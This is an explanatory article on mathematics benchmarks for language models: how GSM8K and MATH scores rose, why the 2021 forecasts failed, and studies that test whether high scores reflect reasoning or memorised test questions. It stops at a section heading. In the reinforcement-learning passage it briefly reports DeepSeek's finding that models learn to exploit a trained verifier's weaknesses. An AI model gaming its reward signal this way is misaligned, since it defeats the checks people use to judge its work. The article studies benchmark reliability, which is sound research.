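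Of the problems from MATH, GPT-f proved 51.4% in algebra and 41.7% in number theory, while GPT-3 had answered only about 6% and 4% in ordinary language. The search program, which used no language model, proved 31.4% and 30.0%. The comparison favors the formal systems because a formal statement usually has to include the answer. The prover only has to show that the answer is right, which can be much easier than finding it.

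Translation is also error-prone. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the benchmark's formal and ordinary-language versions differed for more than half of the problems. They tested systems that had to translate each problem into Lean and then prove it. After they corrected the benchmark, the best result rose from 40% to 70%.

### MATH-500

Many recent scores labelled MATH come from only 500 of its 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI created this subset while developing a verifier that could judge every step of a solution, not just the final answer. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions that a model had written. They needed more problems for this than the 7,500 in the training set, so they moved 4,500 test problems into training and kept the other 500, chosen at random, as their test.

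Their system solved 78.2% of the 500 problems. It chose each answer from 1,860 attempts, so the figure isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.

Because the draw was random, the subset is about as hard as the full test, with a similar mix of subjects and levels. Some papers describe it differently, such as *MARO* (2026), which calls it a selection of high-difficulty problems. That description better fits Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, which consists of the 1,324 hardest questions in the test set. The last column below gives the margin of error for a model that scores about 90%.

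| Version | Questions | How they were chosen | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 5,000 | All | ±0.8 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1,324 | Hardest level only | ±1.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | At random | ±2.6 |

A model's scores on the two tests could therefore differ by two or three points even if its true ability is the same on both. Published tables seldom make this clear. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table of scores, has one column headed MATH, but according to a footnote, models from o1 onwards took MATH-500 while older ones took the full test. GPT-4o scored 76.6% and the later GPT-4.1 scored 82.1%, and some of the difference could come from the change of questions.

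Training data is another reason to keep the two apart. A model trained on the 800,000 step labels that OpenAI published has seen solutions to 90% of the full test. The labels don't cover the remaining 500 problems, but other training data may include some of them. An audit in *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) flagged 67 of the 500 as matching questions in one training set.

A score on the 500-question subset also cannot confirm a score on the full test, because the full test includes those 500 questions. *Moxia* (2026) describes a solver whose developers designed its rules with the full test in view. The paper originally cited the solver's similar scores on the two sets as evidence that it could handle new problems. A later version called the two figures "one measurement read twice" and withdrew the claim.

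## How the scores rose and how the forecasts fared

In 2021 the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 55% on GSM8K. The papers that introduced the tests estimated that larger models of the same kind would need an impractical number of parameters to do well. By 2025, the leading models missed a few percent of the questions on either test.

Part of the early rise came from a voting method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tried on existing models, without further training, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. GPT-4 reached 92.0% on GSM8K, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). DeepSeek (2025) reported that its reasoning model R1 reached 97.3% on MATH-500. The table lists these and other milestones. Its figures for Claude, o1 and o4-mini are scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their own models.

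| Year | Model and method | Tools | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | MATH questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-2 1.5B, direct answer | None | – | 6.9 | 5,000 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| 2021 | GPT-3 175B, verifier picks from 100 attempts | Calculator | 55 | – | – | Cobbe and colleagues |
| 2022 | PaLM 540B, chain of thought | None | 56.9 | 8.8 | 5,000 | Wei and colleagues; Lewkowycz and colleagues |
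| 2022 | PaLM 540B, most common of 40 answers | None | 74.4 | – | – | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B, one attempt | None | 58.8 | 33.6 | 5,000 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B, most common of 40 answers (GSM8K) or 64 (MATH) | None | 78.5 | 50.3 | 5,000 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4, chain of thought | None | 92.0 | – | – | OpenAI |
| 2023 | Fine-tuned GPT-4, step-grading verifier picks from 1,860 attempts | None | – | 78.2 | 500 | Lightman and colleagues |
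| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought | None | 96.4 | – | – | Anthropic |
| 2024 | o1, reasoning model | None | – | 94.8 | 500 | OpenAI |
| 2025 | R1, reasoning model | None | – | 97.3 | 500 | DeepSeek |
| 2025 | o4-mini, reasoning model | None | – | 98.2 | 500 | OpenAI |

Small gaps between rows mean little, because the scores depend on details such as the wording of the prompt. When Wei and colleagues had different people write the prompt's eight worked examples, in fuller or terser styles, LaMDA 137B's score on GSM8K ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%.

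### More mathematical text

Two changes raised the best MATH score from 6.9% to 50.3% in 2022, and Lewkowycz and colleagues measured the effect of each separately. First, they made the Minerva models by further training Google's PaLM models on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text, about half from research papers and half from web pages that contained formulas. Ordinary processing of web pages often drops or garbles formulas, but the researchers kept the notation intact, so the models received an expression such as E = mc² in full.

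The table shows accuracy for PaLM, for Minerva with one attempt per question, and for Minerva when it took the most common answer from many attempts.

| Size | MATH: PaLM | MATH: Minerva | MATH: Minerva, voting | GSM8K: PaLM | GSM8K: Minerva | GSM8K: Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 28.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 68.5 |
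| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 78.5 |

On MATH, training on the right text mattered more than model size. The smallest Minerva model scored 14.1%, while the largest PaLM model, with more than 60 times as many parameters, scored 8.8%.

On GSM8K, the extra text raised the two smaller models' scores a great deal but the largest model's by only 2.3 points. The small gain may be partly because story problems about cookies and wages look little like research papers. The largest model also saw much less of the new text, 26 billion tokens compared with 164 billion for the smallest, and Lewkowycz and colleagues describe it as highly undertrained.

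### Many answers and a vote

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can solve the same problem in several ways. In Wang and colleagues' self-consistency method, the model writes 40 solutions and a program returns the most common final answer. Nobody has to train a verifier or label any data.

The vote works because a problem has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose a model writes the correct answer, 18, in 16 of its 40 attempts, and its 24 mistakes are spread over eight other numbers, none appearing more than five times. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but the vote returns 18. Voting fails when the model makes one particular misreading more often than it reads the problem correctly, because the same wrong number then gets the most votes.

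Voting raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K by 17.9 points, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and a version of GPT-3 trained on code rose by the same amount, from 60.1% to 78.0%. The 20-billion-parameter model UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, because the right answer can't often get the most votes when the model seldom finds it.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. That gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, so these probabilities were little help in choosing between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers trained separate verifiers.

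The price is computation, since 40 attempts cost 40 times as much as one.

### Grading each step

GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, up from 57.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can break down this gain in the same way, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method. It did disclose that GPT-4's training data included part of GSM8K's training set, but not the test questions.

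The GSM8K verifier had learned from final answers alone, so a wrong ten-step solution showed only that there was a mistake somewhere. Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, instead used a method called process supervision, in which people marked each step as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first bad one. Because this labour was expensive, they mainly showed people solutions that their current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

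The new verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, and the system chooses a different attempt.

A verifier trained on final answers did only slightly better than a simple vote among the same solutions. The step-grading verifier did much better than both, and its lead grew when it had more solutions to choose from. Lightman and colleagues then tried all three on more than 200 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and AMC exams, which came out after GPT-4's training text was collected.

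| Way of choosing among 100 attempts | All exams (%) | AMC 10 and 12 only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 61.3 | 32.8 |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 63.8 | 49.1 |
| Verifier trained on steps | 72.9 | 53.2 |

The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained verifiers on the same solutions and changed only the kind of label. Verifiers trained on step labels performed better at every quantity of data, although the labels came from the large verifier instead of people.

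Earlier work on grade school problems had found step labels and final-answer labels about equally good. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, because in their own results a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of final-answer labels.

### Reinforcement learning

Verifiers and voting are used to select among finished attempts, without changing the model that writes them. Reinforcement learning, covered in the section on written steps, trains the model, which learns to check its work within a single attempt.

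DeepSeek tracked the effect on the AIME, the hard exam that supplies many of MATH's level 5 problems. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the 2024 questions at the start of training and 77.9% after 10,400 rounds. Each round had 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of more than 5 million attempts. The score jumped at about round 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens.

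Voting still helped, since the most common of 16 answers was right 86.7% of the time. On MATH-500, R1-Zero scored 95.9% with one attempt per question.

DeepSeek scored reasoning problems by fixed rules, chiefly whether the final answer was correct, instead of using process supervision. It had found that models can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a trained verifier during long reinforcement learning. Even with this cruder signal, its models scored far above the 78.2% that process supervision had reached on MATH-500.

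Worked examples in the prompt had raised scores since GPT-3, but they consistently lowered R1's, so DeepSeek recommends stating the problem without examples.

### Two straight lines

The researchers made the forecasts in the GSM8K and MATH papers the same way. They assumed that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each time the number of parameters grows tenfold, and extended that trend to larger models. Two scores from each paper are enough to reproduce its forecast.

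On GSM8K, a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6%, and Wang and colleagues give 35% for the version with 175 billion. That is roughly 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, reaching 80% would take about four and a half more tenfold increases. The resulting model would have close to the 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, that Cobbe and colleagues estimated with what they called a naive extrapolation. They also thought that the largest GPT-3 would need at least 100 times as much training data to reach 80%.

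The trend on MATH was much flatter. GPT-2's score rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as the model grew from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives the 10³⁵ parameters that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated. But chance could have moved the 1.5-point gain by nearly a point either way, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 10²⁵ to about 10⁸⁰.

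### The professional forecasters

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the MATH paper, wanted a forecast that allowed for new ideas. In 2021 he paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, in which skilled forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on MATH and several other tests over the next four years.

Their central forecast was 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high and wrote at the time that his own range might not have included 50%.

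Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due. A day earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic, because the best published score was still 6.9%. In a review that summer, Steinhardt concluded that progress on MATH had been far faster than the forecasters expected, and that they had expected more than Steinhardt had. But progress was slower than they had forecast on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

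| Forecast from 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 80% on GSM8K needs about 10¹⁶ parameters (Cobbe and colleagues) | 87.3% with 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters, November 2022 |
| 40% on MATH needs about 10³⁵ parameters (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 43.4% with 6 × 10¹⁰ parameters, June 2022 |
| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 (Hypermind forecasters) | 50.3% |
| 52% on MATH by June 2025 (Hypermind forecasters) | About 98% on MATH-500 |

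Models less than half the size of GPT-3 passed both marks set in the two papers. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva did so on MATH, with voting. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, did so on GSM8K after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a verifier to choose among its answers. OpenAI lists Chinchilla's 87.3% as the best earlier result on the test.

### Why the lines failed

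Both lines estimated how far size alone would raise scores if nothing else changed. The estimate for MATH may have been about right. Extended to 540 billion parameters, the line gives about 10%, and PaLM 540B scored 8.8%, though the comparison is loose because PaLM had worked examples in its prompt while GPT-2 had special training. But with no added parameters, the same PaLM scored 33.6% after more training on mathematical text, and 50.3% with voting.

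PaLM's score on GSM8K also rose faster with size when the model wrote out its steps, by about 29 points for each tenfold increase, compared with about 7 when it gave only the answer. Wei and colleagues say that written steps help most when a task takes several steps, the model is large and accuracy has been rising slowly with size, which describes GSM8K in 2021 well.

A straight line was also a doubtful way to forecast accuracy on problems with several steps. As a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its accuracy on five-step problems rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like almost no progress for a long time, followed by a rapid rise that a line fitted to the early scores misses.

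Extrapolation can work well when the method really does stay fixed. OpenAI trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their average training penalty,

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the amount of computation and a, b and c are constants. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's penalty from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. A similar curve predicted how often GPT-4 would pass a group of programming tests, though not the easiest ones, on which it did worse than forecast. OpenAI adds that some abilities remain hard to predict.

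Both 2021 papers favored new methods over building the enormous model. Cobbe and colleagues used their figure to argue for methods "with more favorable scaling laws", and offered verifiers as one. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that MATH would probably need new algorithms from the wider research community. They were right, but neither group suggested how soon the methods would arrive. Two years later, Cobbe and his GSM8K co-author Vineet Kosaraju were among the lead researchers on process supervision.

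Model size grew modestly in the meantime. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 671 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-3, and the model uses only 37 billion for each token.

### When a test stops telling models apart

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score about as high as its questions allow. Their remaining misses come largely from faulty questions, grading errors and chance, so a better model no longer gets a noticeably higher score.

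DeepSeek's results show this happening to MATH. The company tested R1-Zero, the final R1 and three versions in between. Their AIME scores ranged from 59.0% to 79.8%, while their MATH-500 scores stayed between 94.2% and 97.3%. Fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions lowered one version's AIME score by 19 points and its MATH-500 score by less than 2.

GSM8K scores had neared the maximum earlier. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K in 2023 but got only 30 points out of 150 on the 2022 AMC 10, where leaving every answer blank earns 37.5. Anthropic's 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 was among the last GSM8K scores that a leading company included in a product announcement. When OpenAI announced o1 that September, it wrote that GSM8K and MATH no longer separated the best models, and it emphasized the AIME instead. In July 2025 OpenAI stopped adding new models to its public table of scores,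 where the highest MATH score was o4-mini's 98.2%.

### What replaced them

The AIME has 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it. Organisers write two new papers every year, which gives testers 30 questions that models trained earlier can't have seen. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 questions and o1 solved 74%. With only 30 questions, chance can move a score of 80% by about 14 points either way. The AIME also soon became too easy for the best models. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved every question on the 2025 papers without tools.

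Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark that models would take longer to master. It has several hundred original problems by professional mathematicians, many at research level, and Epoch AI keeps most of them unpublished. The answers are still numbers or other objects that a program can check. At first, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of those in the three easier of its four tiers, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

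A third group of tests draws on mathematical Olympiads, whose problems usually require a proof. These sets have to trade newer problems against a larger number of them. MathArena uses newly held competitions, which models are unlikely to have seen, but it had only 162 problems when *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other sets. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied carries.) Omni-MATH has 4,428 problems, collected from a discussion forum and contest pages.

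MathNet is much larger, with 30,676 problems and solutions from 47 countries in 17 languages. They come from 1,595 official contest booklets published from 1985 to 2025, more than 25,000 pages in all. Language models found each problem and its solution in the scanned text. A rule-based program and another language model then checked the matches, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. MathNet keeps 6,400 problems for testing and grades a model's solution against the official one, so a correct final number isn't enough.

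In results Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.3%. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers also gave models a related problem with its solution before asking for an answer, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's accuracy by up to 12% on a set of only 35 problems.

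## Whether high scores show reasoning or memory

GSM8K and MATH have been on the web, answers included, since 2021, so a model that scores 97% may have seen many of the questions in training. People who put high scores down to memory may be making any of three claims:

- Some models memorised test questions.
- Models depend on familiar forms of problem and fail when the form changes.
- The gains in mathematics since 2021 are mostly memory.

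A model may have memorised, say, a few dozen test questions and still solve most new ones.

### How test questions reach the training data

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. This happens most simply when a web crawl picks up a page where someone has posted the questions. MATH was vulnerable to this from the start because its problems came from published contests.

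Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose among versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Either practice can raise a score even if the model never sees a test question.

Developers try to remove test questions from the training data. They usually delete passages whose word sequences overlap too much with the test. This can miss reworded questions, so some developers also compare passages by meaning, using lists of numbers that a model computes for each text. Outsiders can rarely run these checks because few companies publish their training data.

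Outsiders can instead check how predictable a model finds the test questions. Models tend to give higher probability to text they have seen in training. Zhang and colleagues measured this as

(1/*c*) × the sum of log *p* over all tokens in the question,

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token and *c* is the number of characters. Dividing by *c* allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. The test needs the model's probabilities, and a high value is only a hint, since a model that has read many similar problems may also find a new one predictable.

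The most direct check is to write new questions and see whether the score falls.

### New problems of the same kind

Zhang and colleagues, at the data-labelling company Scale AI, did this for GSM8K. They spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a set of problems that people wrote without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other workers then solved every problem, and the researchers discarded any on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers kept 1,205 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

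Comparing scores on GSM8K and the new problems is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. When people were shown five problems and asked to pick the new one, they were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 from GSM8K. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

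The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models. The differences come from unrounded scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 |
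| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | +3.8 |

Chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points for a model that scores 50% and about 2 points for one that scores 90%. The larger drops exceed this. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model, large or small, also scored lower on the new problems, which is hard to explain by chance. Some models that did better on GSM1k may have benefited from slightly easier questions.

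This is good evidence that some models had an unfair advantage on GSM8K, but it also limits how large that advantage could be. Even Yi-6B-Chat, whose score dropped the most of all the models tested, kept more than four-fifths of it. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

The strongest models showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

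Models that could better predict the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.36. The questions were most predictable to Mixtral 8x22B Instruct and least predictable to the original Mixtral 8x22B, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.6 and 2.0 points. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points, although the questions were not especially predictable to it. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded its steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.

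Contamination doesn't always raise a score. The published training data for the Llemma models contains a few GSM8K questions, but the models' scores hardly dropped on new questions.

### The same problems with new names and numbers

GSM1k's problems are new but have the same style as GSM8K's. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether models depend on details of the questions. They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made some problems longer and added irrelevant information to others.

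In one problem, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill over $10, which makes the answer $18.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
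| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were instead trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

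Lower scores on longer problems are weak evidence that models rely on memory. Extra conditions add steps, so people would probably make more mistakes too. o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the test, did not lose accuracy on the longer problems.

The scores with new names and numbers drew a statistical objection. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, looked first at the variation between the 50 sets of questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found surprising. If a model has a probability *p* of solving each question, the number it solves out of 100 varies with a standard deviation of

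√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 0.95 this is 2.2, so scores from 91% to 99% are normal. GPT-4o's ranged from about 91% to 98%.

Their second objection concerns the numbers. In the original question behind the Apple paper's example template, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it cannot produce the original question and its sums are harder. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5 Mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's whole 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B the gap was only 0.8 points.

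Mirzadeh and colleagues answered in a revised version. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so it is wrong to assume a fixed chance of success. They also checked the arithmetic in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% of its equations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a solution with four equations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma's score fell by 8.

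Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. Their analysis did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems, and only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. They also confirmed that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals across the whole set. After they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight.

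Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer statistically significant with any of the alternative prompts. When the models wrote Python code instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, larger numbers no longer lowered their accuracy. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation for the drop other than patterns learned from the training data.

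A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. The comparison uses only 100 original questions, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of more than 6 points, and the test would miss many small drops. Memorised wording probably raised the scores of a few small models from 2024 by several points. The experiment doesn't show that language models in general cannot reason, since GPT-4o's score barely moved when the names and numbers changed.

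### A detail that does not matter

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, but the scores of Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 hardly changed.

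The result may show poor reasoning, or it may show a reasonable guess about what the question means. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a solver may assume that the small kiwis matter too. In one of the Apple paper's examples, a customer buys supplies at stated prices, and the problem asks for the cost now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off, which is a plain mistake. Another example asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well read the question that way, since the word "if" suggests that the donation should change the result.

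*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Across all 945 problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On those 117, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which could be chance.

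The sorting kept a clause saying that a shop gives a discount on 50 or more anchors, when the customer was buying fewer. It removed one saying that a player's three baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change the total.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but the sample is small, so a drop of a few points could go unnoticed. The sorting may also have made the test easier, because it kept only clauses that a language model had already classified as irrelevant. When Claude did the sorting instead, it kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the two models often classified clauses differently. But the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

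### Problems whose usual method fails

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution the same. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also tested changes that require a different method. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The simple edit needs the same method as the original. The hard edit changes only a few words or symbols, but the original method no longer works. Both edits change the answer, so a model that repeats the original answer is wrong.

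In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second must therefore sit between the other two, which gives 20 of the 720 possible orders, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this in half of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it applied the original condition and answered 1/12.

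| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. Some of that drop comes from the added difficulty rather than memory, and people would probably do worse on these problems too. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's to a remembered method that no longer applied. These shares are very rough because the samples were so small.

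The models rarely recited whole solutions. For most of them, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem. Their mistakes were usually subtler, such as ignoring a changed condition. Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped the larger models solve some hard edited problems they had failed, but misled them on others they had solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall.

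The clearest case of memorised questions is MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on rewritten versions of GSM8K and MATH training problems. About three-fifths of the 279 problems came from MATH's training set, and the rest from its test set. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the originals from the training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. After simple edits to the training problems, its score on them fell to 7.3%. Training on those problems was legitimate, but a leaked test question could inflate a score in the same way. The stronger models had no such gap, and o1-mini solved 93.9% of the training problems and 94.8% of the test problems.

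These results support the claim that models rely on familiar forms of problems, but they also show that stronger models rely on them less, at least when only the details change. Older models' scores had fallen by 58% to 80% on an earlier set that varied the numbers in MATH problems. Huang and colleagues found no drops that large among the leading models.

Their newest models date from around the start of 2025, so the scores can't show how large the gap is now. Later work suggests that models are still somewhat sensitive to a question's form. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of easy questions correctly on a single try. On average, though, they got every reworded version right on every repeat for only 85.8% of the questions.

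### Faults in the questions

A model can also lose marks because the question or its official answer is wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, in which every question should have one clear answer. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected the ones that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong official answers and removed faulty questions.

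One GSM8K problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". In a problem from SVAMP, a set of short word problems, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the official answer is 2.

Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 questions from a sample of 300 in GSM8K and corrected one, a total of 9%, although their introduction gives a figure of 5%. Both figures are well above the 1.7% that Cobbe and colleagues estimated when they built the test. The true rate could be higher still, because the method misses a faulty question if every model gives the official answer.

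| Test | Questions kept | Average mistakes before cleaning | Average mistakes after cleaning | Share of mistakes due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 274 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SVAMP | 273 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |

Flawed questions caused about half of the remaining mistakes on GSM8K and three-quarters of those on SVAMP. The rest were the models' own errors. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each missed one of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, o1 missed two, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o missed seven. Two models could therefore both score 97% on the original test even if one makes almost no real mistakes and the other makes several times as many.

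The figures also show a possible sign of memory, which Vendrow and colleagues don't discuss. Cleaning removed or corrected 27 questions but eliminated only about five mistakes per model, so the average model must have given the official answer to about 22 of them. The intended meaning of many of these questions is probably easy to guess, but a model could also have memorized the answer to a contradictory question from its training data.

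One kind of real mistake seems to come from relying on a familiar type of problem. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students travel in 6-seat buses, which takes exactly 737 buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated 737 correctly, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. Textbook bus problems usually do need rounding up. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote similar problems with prime numbers as answers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time.

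### How much of the gain is memory

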